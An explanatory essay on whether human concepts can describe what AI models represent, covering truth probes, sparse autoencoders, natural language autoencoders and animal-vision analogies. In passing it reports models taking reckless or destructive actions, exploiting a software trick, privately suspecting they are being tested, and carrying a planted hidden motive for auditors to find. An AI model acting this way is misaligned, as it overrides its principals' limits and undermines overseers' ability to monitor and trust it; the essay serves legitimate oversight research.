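# Perceptual mismatch between humans and AI models as a problem for concept-level oversight

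## Describing a model in human concepts, and the argument that this may fail

People often check an AI model by using concepts they understand to describe what the model represents and uses. This is called concept-level oversight. For example, a hospital may want to know whether an image model has registered a tumour in a scan, and a safety team may want to know whether a language model represents a statement as false. This method works to the extent that human concepts fit what happens inside the model. They may not always fit, because a model can distinguish things in an input that a person treats as the same, or the reverse. If this perceptual mismatch were large enough, a model could depend on something for which nobody has a concept.

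In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested whether something inside a language model separates true sentences from false ones. They gave four models true and false sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France," and tried to determine whether each sentence was true from the numbers inside the model rather than from its answers.

### Activations, directions and probes

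A neural network receives its input as numbers (the brightness of each pixel, or a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word) and transforms them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, combines the results and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate lists are the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the four models, has 32 layers, and its activation at each layer holds 4,096 numbers for every word or piece of a word. Poulis and colleagues used the activation at the closing full stop, where it can contain information from the whole sentence.

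One can treat those 4,096 numbers as the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, so each sentence has a position in that space. If true sentences tend to lie further along a certain line than false ones, regardless of their other differences, that line is a direction that carries a feature. A feature is a property of the input that the model computes and can use for prediction. The direction usually mixes many of the 4,096 numbers, and no single number has to correlate with truth. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that high-level features generally take this form. It has a good deal of support and some known exceptions. For example, *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites work on models that arrange weekdays and months in a circle.

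Researchers look for such a direction with a probe, a small classifier trained on examples that people have labelled. For example, if activations had three numbers instead of 4,096, two true sentences might give (3, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 2), which average to (4, 1, 1). Two false sentences might give (1, 2, 1) and (1, 4, 1), which average to (1, 3, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (3, −2, 0). The point halfway between the averages is (2.5, 2, 1).

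A new sentence has the activation (4, 2, 5). Subtracting the halfway point gives (1.5, 0, 4). Multiplying each of these numbers by the matching number in the direction and adding the products gives 3 × 1.5 + (−2) × 0 + 0 × 4 = 4.5. This is positive, so the probe classifies the sentence as true.

*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) uses this kind of averaging, with fifty labelled examples, to find a direction for correctness. Poulis and colleagues use an optimiser to find the direction instead. Their probe computes p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training examples, w is the direction, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number into a probability. For the toy sentence, p = σ(4.5), which is about 0.99.

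In the toy example, the third number is 5 for the new sentence, higher than in any of the four training sentences, but the probe gives it no weight. The model might rely on this number heavily, but a probe can find only what differs between its labeled groups, which here were "true" and "false".

A probe may not track the concept it is named after. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain affirmative sentences, and from layer 4 onwards the probes separated true sentences of this kind from false ones almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes got negated sentences backwards, classifying a true sentence such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. They scored close to 0 on a measure where 1 means perfect separation and 0 means perfect reversal. A direction that tracked whether the city and the country belong together, and ignored the "not", would produce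 this pattern. The problem went away in the middle layers, but an overseer who had stopped at layer 7 would have had a probe that scored very well on affirmative sentences and was wrongly labelled a truth probe.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets three criteria, adapted from Jacqueline Harding, for saying that an activation represents a property. First, the activation must carry information about the property, which is all that a successful probe establishes. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it damages performance. Third, misrepresentation must be possible. If an experimenter copies the relevant information into the activation for another input, the model should become more likely to treat that input as having the property.

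A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a dictionary of directions from a large collection of activations, without using labels. It must rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of only a few dictionary entries. If the dictionary contained (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), it could rebuild the toy activation (4, 2, 5) as twice the first plus five times the second, and so would capture the third number, which the probe ignored. Human concepts enter afterwards, when a person or another language model looks at the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and writes a label for it. One entry, or feature, from early versions of Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview was labelled "rootkit/backdoor". According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a digest of the company's analyses, that feature was active while the model exploited a software trick it had discovered. Ayonrinde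 and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses this method is committed to the theory that features lie along directions and that few of them are active at once.

### What overseers want from the descriptions

The most obvious use of such a description is to predict what a model will do in untested cases. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the auditor trains a probe on roughly 5,000 transcripts per model to decide whether a reply is a lie. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. The auditor then tests the probe in three other settings to see whether it detects lies unlike those in its training set. Here too, the evidence may not justify the name. In a control experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes could still distinguish which instructions a model had received when the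 inserted reply asserted nothing, so a high score may reflect only the instruction to lie.

Overseers also want to know the reasons that a model's output leaves out. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of a model turns an activation into a passage of English and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the passage alone. The two copies are trained together to make the rebuilding accurate. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the passages indicated a suspicion of being tested 16% of the time, although the model's text never mentioned one. In ordinary use, the figure was below 1%. Anthropic also had an automated auditor investigate a model that researchers had given a hidden motive. The auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with these passages, and in fewer than 3% with other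 tools.

Researchers can also use these descriptions to correct a model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that descriptions of the model's activations repeated the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker, which led them to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. They could also edit a description, turn it back into numbers and push the model's activation in the corresponding direction. Replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description of a half-written couplet changed the rhyme about half the time.

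Official safety documents now describe models in human concepts. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions, and that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". "Transgressive" is a human concept, and the model may well have a similar one. But an overseer who wants to predict the next reckless action also needs to know whether the model's concept covers the same actions.

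According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), a central difficulty for regulators is whether interpretability can support credible claims that dangerous mechanisms are absent, and this problem is largely unsolved even for models whose weights are public. To report that nothing dangerous is present, an overseer needs a list of concepts that covers everything dangerous, including whatever nobody has thought to name. This is harder than reporting that a model represents deception, which requires one good match for that concept.

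### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on such a list runs as follows.

1. Training rewards a model for using any regularity that improves its predictions.
2. Some of those regularities lie outside human perception.
3. Overseers describe models in human concepts.
4. Features that rest on such regularities have no accurate description in those concepts.

If all four hold, concept-level oversight misses or misdescribes part of what drives the model.

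Misdescribing a model's concept is probably more dangerous than having no description for it, because a wrong description looks like success. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, recall an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. Its output was mostly correct, but its users had the wrong idea of what it had learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, raise a similar concern about a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers found in a language model. The neuron's activity correlated reasonably well with human judgements of sentiment, but Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in systematic ways that nobody has yet worked out.

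The weakest step in the argument is from premise 2 to premise 4. Humans cannot see ultraviolet light, but physicists describe it accurately, so a regularity that humans cannot perceive is not necessarily beyond human concepts. Instruments and theory might make such regularities describable, so premise 4 needs its own support. The argument also does not establish how much of the model oversight would miss. It could be a small part that never affects anything important, or most of the model.

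### What would count for and against each premise

Premise 1 comes close to describing what training is. The usual objective scores predictions and has no term for whether a person could follow how the model reached them. But a model may not learn a regularity that is present in the data, because it is hard to compute or because an easier one is sufficient. An experimenter can test this by planting a predictive cue in the training data that people would not use, then checking whether the model's predictions follow it. If models regularly failed to learn such cues, the premise would be much weaker. Language models are a special case because, as Pierucci and colleagues note, they learn mainly from text that people wrote, so human categories are among the strongest regularities available.

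Premise 2 is that some useful regularities lie outside human perception. A convincing example would be a cue that helps the model on new data and that people cannot detect even with time, practice and a hint. The snow behind the wolves does not qualify, since anyone can see it once someone points it out. The premise would look doubtful if every candidate turned out to be a quirk of one dataset or something people could learn to detect. Animals make the premise plausible even before such an example is found, because each species has its own Umwelt, Jakob von Uexküll's word for the part of the world that an organism can sense and act on. Edge's *The Umwelt* gives the example of the blind and deaf tick, which senses temperature and the odour of butyric acid.

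Premise 3 is a claim about what researchers do, and Pierucci and colleagues checked it by reading researchers' methods. They observe that probes need labels and that safety tests start from categories someone has already defined, such as deception, power-seeking or sycophancy. People cannot label facts they cannot observe, which is the starting point of a separate problem, eliciting latent knowledge. Sparse autoencoders are a partial exception, because they find directions before anyone names them. But researchers commonly judge the results by whether the directions then receive sensible labels. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) identifies an often implicit assumption behind this practice, that the features correspond to human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that what interpretability finds may look familiar because of where researchers have searched. Evidence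 against the premise would be working oversight that locates internal structure, measures its effects and acts on them without translating that structure into human concepts.

Premise 4, that the resulting features have no accurate human description, is the hardest to settle. Pierucci and colleagues offer a counting argument. A model with N possible internal states has 2^N ways of dividing them into two groups. Even a toy activation of three numbers, each with ten possible values, has 1,000 states and 2^1000 possible distinctions, far more than anyone could write down. This is correct but proves little, because nearly all of those divisions are arbitrary and play no part in the model's computation. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and leave open the empirical question of whether a trained model uses any distinction that people cannot express.

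They would accept a feature as a candidate if researchers can locate it repeatedly and altering it changes the model's behaviour, but attempts to name it fail or produce a different name each time. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin and Goetschalckx, 2026) offers two ways to test the naming condition in image models. One measures whether a person can predict where a feature will be active in a new image, and the other whether a person can accurately describe what it represents. Success on both would count against premise 4 for that feature. Failure is weaker evidence for the premise, because the people may have seen poor examples, or the extraction method may have combined several things into one feature. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues leave a similar uncertainty. Their passages recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, and the rest might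 equally be something English has no words for, noise, or detail that doesn't fit in a short passage.

The argument also depends on what counts as an "accurate" description. Hewitt and colleagues grant that any concept may have a description in ordinary language, though possibly a long and cumbersome one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" only for those that are effectively untranslatable. They call the opposite hope, that humans can understand everything important in such a model's behaviour, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. A weaker version says "most" instead of "everything". They think interpretability research needs at least the weaker version, but they offer no argument that it is true. An overseer's needs fall somewhere between these positions, since a forty-page description of one feature might be perfectly accurate but no help to someone who has to decide that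 afternoon whether to release the model.

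## How biologists study signals they cannot perceive

Biologists have spent more than a century describing animals that respond to things people cannot sense. Their work is a good test of the step from premise 2 to premise 4 because it shows how accurately people can describe a signal they do not perceive.

Von Uexküll, an Estonian biologist, used the blind tick to explain what he meant by an Umwelt. *The mind of other species* (Evolving Thoughts, 2010) quotes his description of how a female finds her way to the top of a tall blade of grass using only her skin's general sensitivity to light. There she waits for a mammal, lets go when she smells its butyric acid, and recognises by the warmth whether she has landed on it. The colour of the grass and the shape of the mammal make no difference to her. Biologists can apply this idea by finding out which physical conditions change the tick's behaviour,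 and how, without having to imagine being a tick.

Bees can detect ultraviolet light, which has wavelengths of 10 to 400 nanometres, too short for most people to see. Chittka and Brockmann (2005), in *Perception Space*, explain that humans and bees each have three types of colour receptor. The human types respond most strongly to blue, green and red light, and the bee types to ultraviolet, blue and green. The yellow iris looks almost uniformly yellow to a person, but a photograph taken through an ultraviolet filter, in Chittka's *More Than Attraction*, shows a black centre, which absorbs ultraviolet, and edges that reflect it. According to Yong, in *How Science Came To See Ultraviolet Light In Animals*, sunflowers and marigolds have similar bullseye patterns, which usually mark where the nectar is.

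### What human eyes got wrong

Crab spiders sit on flowers and ambush visiting insects. They reflect so much ultraviolet that a bee can easily see them, and Yong explains that some of them catch bees by standing out. People long thought the spiders' colour was camouflage because it seems to match the flower to human eyes.

Biologists were also wrong about how common ultraviolet vision is. In the 1880s John Lubbock used a prism to shine a spectrum onto ants, and noticed that they fled even from the area just beyond the violet end, which looked dark to him. Bees and minnows turned out to see ultraviolet too, but biologists still assumed the ability was rare. In the 1980s they found it in many birds, reptiles, fish and insects, but assumed mammals lacked it. After a 1991 study found it in mice, rats and gerbils, they assumed only small mammals had it. In the 2010s Glen Jeffery found that reindeer,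 dogs, cats and cows can detect ultraviolet too. Most animals that see colour can see ultraviolet, and Yong thinks researchers believed otherwise for so long because they could not see it themselves.

Birds are the best-measured case. Ornithologists had classed many songbird species as having males and females of the same colours. In 2005 Muir Eaton checked 139 of these species against a model of bird vision. Hernández‐Palma (2016), in *Light matters*, reports that in 92.8% of them the sexes differed by more than the model's usual threshold for what a bird can distinguish. Burns and Shultz (2012), in *Widespread Cryptic Dichromatism and Ultraviolet Reflectance*, found that among tanagers and their relatives, the sexes look different to humans in about half of the species and to birds in 97%.

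Errors like this can spread to other questions. Earlier studies, several of which relied on human scoring, had reported that colour differences between the sexes shrink at higher altitudes. Villar, Marino and Gosler (2025), in *Sexual dichromatism increases with altitude in birds with ultraviolet sensitive vision*, compared human scores with scores from a model of bird vision for 596 songbird species. The human scores showed no trend with altitude, but the model's scores showed the difference increasing. They suggest that females at high altitude have more reason to be choosy and that males signal to them mainly in ultraviolet, but this explanation is speculative.

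However, human vision is often a decent guide to bird coloration. In *Human Vision can Provide a Valid Proxy for Avian Perception of Sexual Dichromatism*, Seddon, Tobias, Eaton and colleagues (2010) concluded that human scores of color differences between the sexes were good enough for comparing species of antbird. In *Using Human Vision to Detect Variation in Avian Coloration*, Bergeron and Fuller (2017) compared 73 patches of plumage from 14 species with the pictures in a printed field guide, whose colors depend on the painter's vision and the printer's inks. Every patch differed from its picture at some wavelengths, but variation among the patches was much the same in the plumage and the pictures, with a correlation of 0.91 along the main axis of variation. Bergeron and Fuller limit their conclusion to the wavelengths people can see, and warn that the small remaining differences could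 still matter for survival or mating.

People can also see features of a signal that its receiver cannot. Male jumping spiders of the species *Saitis barbipes* court females by waving a pair of legs with red and black patches. In *The jumping spider Saitis barbipes lacks a red photoreceptor*, Glenszczyk, Outomuro and colleagues (2021) found no receptor for red in the spiders' retinas, so females do not see the red that stands out to people. In *Von Uexküll Revisited*, Caves, Nowicki and Johnsen (2019) list attaching too much importance to what people find striking as one of three common biases in research on animals. The other two are making untested assumptions about how animals perceive a stimulus and assuming that they divide up the sensory world as scientists do.

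### Four steps for studying an unseen signal

Biologists correct for the limits of their own senses in four steps. They measure the signal with an instrument, model how the animal's sensors respond to it, test whether the animal can detect differences in it, and then alter the signal to see whether the animal's behaviour changes.

Hernández-Palma's study shows how the first two steps work. She took museum specimens of 33 Amazonian species whose sexes look alike to people and shone a xenon lamp on five to ten patches of plumage. She recorded how much light each patch reflected at every wavelength from 300 to 700 nanometres, which gave a curve that does not depend on any observer's vision.

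To model a receptor, one multiplies three quantities at each wavelength: the light falling on the feather, the fraction that the feather reflects, and the receptor's sensitivity. Adding the products over all wavelengths gives a number proportional to the light that the receptor catches:

Q = ∫ I(λ) R(λ) S(λ) dλ

One receptor cannot distinguish colour from brightness, because a moderate light at its best wavelength and a strong light at a poor one can produce the same response. The animal has to compare receptors of different types. Vorobyev and Osorio published a model of this comparison in 1998, and Clark, Santer and Brebner (2017), in *A generalized equation for the calculation of receptor noise limited colour distances*, set out its assumptions. Colour depends only on differences between the receptors' responses, the animal ignores overall brightness when judging colour, and random noise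 in the receptors limits which differences it can detect. For an animal with two receptor types, the distance between two colours is

ΔS = |Δf₁ − Δf₂| / √(e₁² + e₂²)

Here Δf is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the signals the two stimuli produce in one receptor type, and e is the standard deviation of that receptor's noise.

Suppose an animal has an ultraviolet receptor and a green one, each with noise of 0.1. Two petals produce the same signal in the green receptor, but the first produces a 30% stronger signal in the ultraviolet receptor. Then Δf₁ = ln 1.3, or about 0.262, and Δf₂ = ln 1 = 0. The denominator is √(0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.141, so ΔS is about 1.9. This is above the usual threshold of 1, so the animal should be able to tell the petals apart.

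An observer with blue and green receptors gets the same signals from both petals. Both logarithms are 0, so ΔS is 0 and would stay 0 even with lower noise. ΔS would also be 0 for the first animal if one petal reflected 30% more light at every wavelength, because the two logarithms would be equal and cancel. The petals would differ in brightness, which this model leaves out.

Clark and colleagues extended the formula to any number of receptor types. For each pair of types, they divide (Δfᵢ − Δfⱼ)² by eᵢ²eⱼ². They then add up the results, divide that total by the sum of 1/eᵢ² over all the types, and take the square root. With two types, this reduces to the formula above. For a bee with noise of 0.1 in each of its three types, the same petals would give a value of about 2.1.

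The choice of threshold strongly affects the results. In the two-receptor example, a threshold of 1 corresponds to an ultraviolet difference of about 15% and a threshold of 2 to about 33%, so the two petals would count as distinguishable at the first threshold but not the second. Villar and colleagues note that critics consider 1 too generous for animals in the wild. When the threshold rises from 1 to 2, the share of bird species whose sexes differ falls from 81.8% to 27.3% in Hernández-Palma's sample. In Eaton's, it falls from 92.8% to 60.4%, which is still most of the species.

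In the third step, biologists test the animal's behaviour to find out where the threshold really lies. *Colour discrimination thresholds vary throughout colour space in a reef fish* reports that thresholds for strongly saturated colours ranged from 1.3 to 5.8, depending on which colours the fish had to tell apart. A calculated ΔS of 1.5 therefore isn't enough to show whether the fish can distinguish two colours, and biologists still need to test it. Behavioural tests can also confirm predictions that nobody could make by looking. Bees cannot distinguish a mixture of orange light at 590 nanometres and blue light at 440 from pure blue-green at 490, and ultraviolet mixed with blue-green in the right proportion looks the same to them as white.

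An animal may detect a difference without using it, so the last step is to alter the signal. To test an ultraviolet marking, an experimenter could put an ultraviolet-blocking filter between the animal and the marking. *Through an animal's eye* (Brebner, Loconsole and colleagues, 2024) describes a more surprising case in a jumping spider that eats mosquitoes. The spiders pounced on stick-figure mosquitoes just as readily when the figures were in pieces, as long as the pieces kept the same angles to one another. To a person, a mosquito in pieces looks very different from a whole one, and researchers could learn that the spiders treat them alike only by taking the figure apart.

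Altering a signal can introduce problems. Zebrafish reliably showed fear of a robotic copy of their predator but not of a computer animation of it. We may learn little from this about how they recognise predators, because screens mix three colours chosen for human eyes and differ from real objects in other ways. A standard screen also refreshes 60 times a second, which looks steady to a person, but a honeybee can see flicker at up to about 200 times a second.

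### Noticing a signal and understanding it

One lesson of this history is that perception limits what people notice, even when they know about the limit. In visual learning experiments, bee researchers often punish wrong choices with quinine solution, which tastes bad to bees. It looks like water to a person, but it absorbs ultraviolet, so a bee might be able to see which drop to avoid. Brebner and colleagues found 22 recent papers that used quinine in this way, and none of them mentioned the problem, although bees' ultraviolet vision is well known in the field. The problem may not have affected the results, because bees in earlier control experiments failed to learn to avoid the drops, but the background in those experiments may have hidden the colour. Only two of the 22 papers reported enough about the lighting and background to check.

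People came to understand ultraviolet without seeing it. Researchers can map a bee's colours even though, as Chittka and Brockmann accept, nobody can imagine what those colours are like. On the map, the distance between two colours predicts how well bees can tell them apart, and a mixture falls between its components. For most purposes, an overseer would want the same from a description of a model's concept. Innes Cuthill, who studies colour vision, told Yong that ultraviolet is "just another color". Ultraviolet therefore satisfies premise 2 but fails premise 4, at least with regard to how bees use it.

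Ultraviolet was an easy case because physicists already knew about it, and wavelength gave biologists a scale on which to place it. Smells have no such scale. In a study that Chittka and Brockmann discuss, Guerrieri and colleagues trained bees to associate one of 16 odours with sugar, then tested how they responded to the other 15. A three-dimensional map of the odours accounted for much of the bees' behaviour. One dimension corresponded to the length of the molecule's carbon chain, and the other two to its chemical group. But the bees sometimes responded as if odour A were more like odour B than B was like A, which an ordinary map cannot show because its distances are the same in both directions. Even this partial success depended on existing chemistry. If an AI model relied on a regularity that no existing science describes, overseers would have to develop the description themselves, or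 perhaps learn the concept through practice.

### How far the comparison applies to AI models

A bee receives light that a human eye does not detect, but a person and a model can work from the same image file or text, so usually neither has an input that the other lacks. They still take in different amounts of detail. A person sees the file through a screen and a pair of noisy eyes, while a network receives brightness values of 128 and 129 as different numbers. The network has no receptor noise, so there is no e in the formula to limit how small a difference it could distinguish. Whether it uses such a small difference depends on its training.

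The first two steps of the biologists' method are nearly trivial for a model, because engineers know exactly what numbers go in. Any perceptual mismatch must come mostly from how the model processes those numbers, and this is where biology helps least. Brebner and colleagues observe that researchers know far more about how animals' sense organs receive signals than about how animals process them. The spider that pounces on a stick-figure mosquito in pieces is a better comparison for a model than the bee on its iris, because a person can see everything in the stick figure and still be wrong about what the spider responds to.

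The comparison is also too pessimistic because a model's insides are much easier to study than an animal's. Physiologists have found at least seven types of neuron in the bee's visual system that compare signals from different colour receptors. Behavioural tests suggest that two such comparisons are enough, but almost any two would fit the data, so Chittka and Brockmann could not say which ones the bee uses. Someone with access to a model's weights can record every activation, change any of them, and rerun the same input as often as necessary. The fourth step can then take place inside the model, as when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rhyme of a couplet by editing an activation. This should make it much easier to find out what a model uses. It does not supply a description, though, because a direction among 4,096 numbers does not come with a scale like wavelength, against which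 a biologist can plot the response of a bee's neuron.

Models also learn largely from material that people made, whereas bees evolved to find nectar. This could bring a model's Umwelt closer to a human one, since the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis relates the similarity between learners to how far their circumstances overlap, but it does not guarantee that the model perceives as people do. The Transmitter's *Seeing the world as animals do* discusses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers have used to train many image models. People chose and framed those photographs, and networks trained on them became good models of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. The networks still differ from brains in which changes to an image they tolerate and in how they generalise. The article suggests that still photographs leave out the experience of moving through the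 world. If so, a model trained only on pictures that people took can still learn different regularities from the ones people use. The animal evidence cannot show whether people are unable to detect any of these regularities, as they are with ultraviolet.

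## Cues that people cannot detect, do not notice or have no name for

Premise 2 is that humans cannot perceive some useful regularities. People can miss a cue for at least four reasons, and not all of them support the premise.

An undetectable cue is a difference too small or too faint for human senses. An unnoticed cue is one that people could detect but have never looked for, like the snow behind the wolves. An unnamed cue affects people's judgements although they cannot say what it is. An aggregate cue consists of many parts that anyone can see, but they predict something only when added together.

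### How to tell them apart

An experimenter can test whether people can detect a cue by having them guess, telling them whether they were right, and letting them practise. *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers* describes a test of this kind, in which lay observers looked at a mammogram (a breast X-ray) for as long as they liked, pressed a button to say whether it showed cancer, and heard a sound if they were right. When half the images show cancer, guessing gives a score of about 50%. If people still do no better than guessing after long practice on images that differ only in the cue, they probably cannot detect it.

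It is hard to know how much practice is enough. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, participants spent about nine hours on 6,470 images and learned from feedback alone to recognise abnormal mammograms from an overall impression. Some learned much better than others, and the skill faded without further practice. A neural network did much worse on these mammograms, sometimes no better than chance, so people can also detect things that a model misses.

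Giving people a hint such as "look at the background" distinguishes cues they hadn't noticed from cues they can't detect. If they could see the cue all along, their scores improve immediately.

To test whether experts use a cue they have not named, an experimenter can ask the best performers to write instructions for beginners. If beginners still can't do the task with the instructions, the experts are using something they have not put into words. Most people can tell a man's face from a woman's but would struggle to write such instructions. *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* lists some of the cues, including distances between points on the face and the contrast between the lips and the surrounding skin. Each cue is unreliable alone, but people combine them without effort. Researchers found these cues by measuring faces, so it may be possible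 to describe a cue even when the people who use it cannot name it.

People can detect aggregate cues if they are allowed to count. Suppose 10% of one person's "random" digits are sevens, compared with 12% of another's. A single digit is almost no evidence of who wrote it. In 100 digits, the share of sevens varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points, which hides the 2-point difference. In 10,000 digits, the standard deviation is only 0.3 points, so the difference is obvious to anyone who counts, though probably not to anyone who just reads the digits.

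Only undetectable cues clearly support premise 2. The best candidates are non-robust features, which tiny changes to an image can remove. Aggregate cues also support the premise if "perception" means looking without counting, but they give little support to premise 4, since "12% sevens" describes such a cue well. Cues can also change category, since practice may let people detect one that seemed undetectable, and people may learn to name one they had only sensed, as grandmasters might with chess concepts taken from a model.

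### Sex in photographs of the retina

The best-known candidate for a cue beyond human perception comes from photographs of the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict things that doctors normally learn from a questionnaire or a blood test. The network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in two separate groups of patients. AUC here is the probability that the network gives a higher "male" score to a randomly chosen man's photograph than to a randomly chosen woman's, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The journal version, published in 2018, surprised many ophthalmologists, who had not been trained to tell sex from these photographs and had no reason to think it possible. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability,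 and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues later tested 26 ophthalmologists, who did no better than chance or than 31 people without medical expertise.

Poplin and colleagues made maps of the image regions that mattered most for each prediction. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from smaller, less powerful networks than the one that scored 0.97, so they are only a rough guide to what that network used. They also mark only a location and don't show what differs there between men and women.

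Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, trained their own network, which identified sex correctly in 82.9% of photographs, and used it to test possible explanations. In women with two X chromosomes, each cell switches one off at random, which might leave a pattern in the retina. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they cannot have this pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs of people with Turner syndrome as female, so Dieck and colleagues rejected this explanation.

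The researchers had more success when they covered parts of each photograph with grey squares and recorded how the network's output changed. The area around the optic disc mattered in about 80% of 120 photographs. After looking through hundreds of photographs, they noticed that the angles between the blood vessels in this area tended to differ between men and women.

They then built an online quiz to find out whether people could use such features. The quiz explained what to look for, gave 50 practice photographs with feedback and then tested people on 50 more. The 210 participants averaged 54%, slightly better than guessing. The best scored around 70%, but even if all 210 had guessed, the top score would be expected to be about 69%.

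Delavari and colleagues took a more systematic approach, using visualisations of a trained network to list 14 ways in which male and female eyes might differ. Nine of these held up in 100 new photographs, and five of the nine held up again in another 400. In male eyes, the blood vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points, and they covered more of one quadrant of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker. After brief training on these differences, the ophthalmologists who had been guessing improved greatly, with an effect size of 2.63 standard deviations.

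These cues were therefore mostly unnoticed. Total vessel length is also partly an aggregate cue, because a doctor can see every vessel but does not normally add up their lengths.

It is less clear whether measurable features explain everything the network does. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that a combination of features, including vessel angles, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it, gave an AUC of 0.779 in young adults. Delavari and colleagues object that the original analysis tested about 40 measurements on the same data without correcting for multiple tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 40 measurements unrelated to sex would produce about two false discoveries.

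The gap between 0.779 and 0.97 may also overstate how much the named features miss, since the two figures come from different populations. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, used 135,667 photographs from a mixed clinical population, and their network reached only 0.80. A fair comparison would test the named features and the network on the same eyes.

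The evidence also does not establish that the network uses the named features. Delavari and colleagues showed that male and female eyes differ in five ways, but not that altering these features changes the network's output. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, came closer to showing this. They trained an image generator to redraw a photograph with one attribute strengthened or weakened, kept the attributes that changed the classifier's output most, and asked a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists what each one was. For retinas, this revealed previously unreported sex differences.

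The method can also expose cues that have little to do with the body. Eye makeup was one of the attributes it found in a different task, where a classifier predicted low haemoglobin from photographs of the outside of the eye. Ophthalmologists had half-jokingly suggested to Dieck and colleagues that traces of mascara might explain the retinal result.

Dieck and colleagues think the network's advantage over people points to further features that may be "unconceivable to us". That is possible, but we would also expect this advantage if the network measured ordinary features more precisely than a person can and weighed them better. The retinal studies do show that a model can use a cue before any expert knows it is there. But they have become weaker evidence for premise 2, because it turned out that people can be taught several of the candidate cues.

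### Recorded race in X-rays

Radiologists had generally assumed that they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray and that race therefore played no part in reading one. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category distinct from genetic ancestry. The networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from datasets they had not trained on. Networks could also predict race from CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck.

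Obvious explanations did not account for the networks' ability to predict race from medical images. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached at most 0.65. However, the AUC fell substantially, to 0.75, when Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on data with diseases equally distributed across racial groups. This could mean that disease matters more than the other controls suggest, or that balancing the data left the network less to learn from.

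They then filtered the images to find out where the information was, removing either the edges and fine texture or the broad shapes. The networks still did well on images with only broad, blurry shapes, until the blurring became severe. The networks also did well on images with only fine detail, even when the filtering went far beyond the point where the radiologists on the team could tell that they were looking at an X-ray.

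Shrinking the images had surprisingly little effect. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at 160 × 160 pixels and was still better than chance at 4 × 4, where the image is only sixteen grey squares. Adding noise reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72. In most cases, one ninth of the image gave almost as good a result as the whole.

These tests are strong evidence against a single local cue, such as a label in one corner. They are weaker evidence about whether people could detect the signal. A radiologist who cannot recognise a filtered image as an X-ray might still learn to sort such images into two groups, given a few thousand examples and feedback. Gichoya and colleagues did not run that experiment, so their evidence about human ability is mainly what radiologists believe they can do. Before their training session, the ophthalmologists would presumably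 also have said that they could not detect a patient's sex.

A signal that survives in every part of an image may also come partly from how the image was taken, because exposure affects the whole picture. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), the radiology researcher William Lotter traced part of the networks' ability to recognise race to image acquisition settings, and found that correcting for them reduced the tendency to miss disease in underserved groups. *RadDiff* (2026) describes a tool that puts the differences between two sets of medical images into words. The tool compared X-rays that a classifier had confidently labelled White with others it had confidently labelled Asian, and the study concludes that such predictions depend largely on "non-biological confounders". That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the comparison supports, since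 the classifier may not use the differences the tool found.

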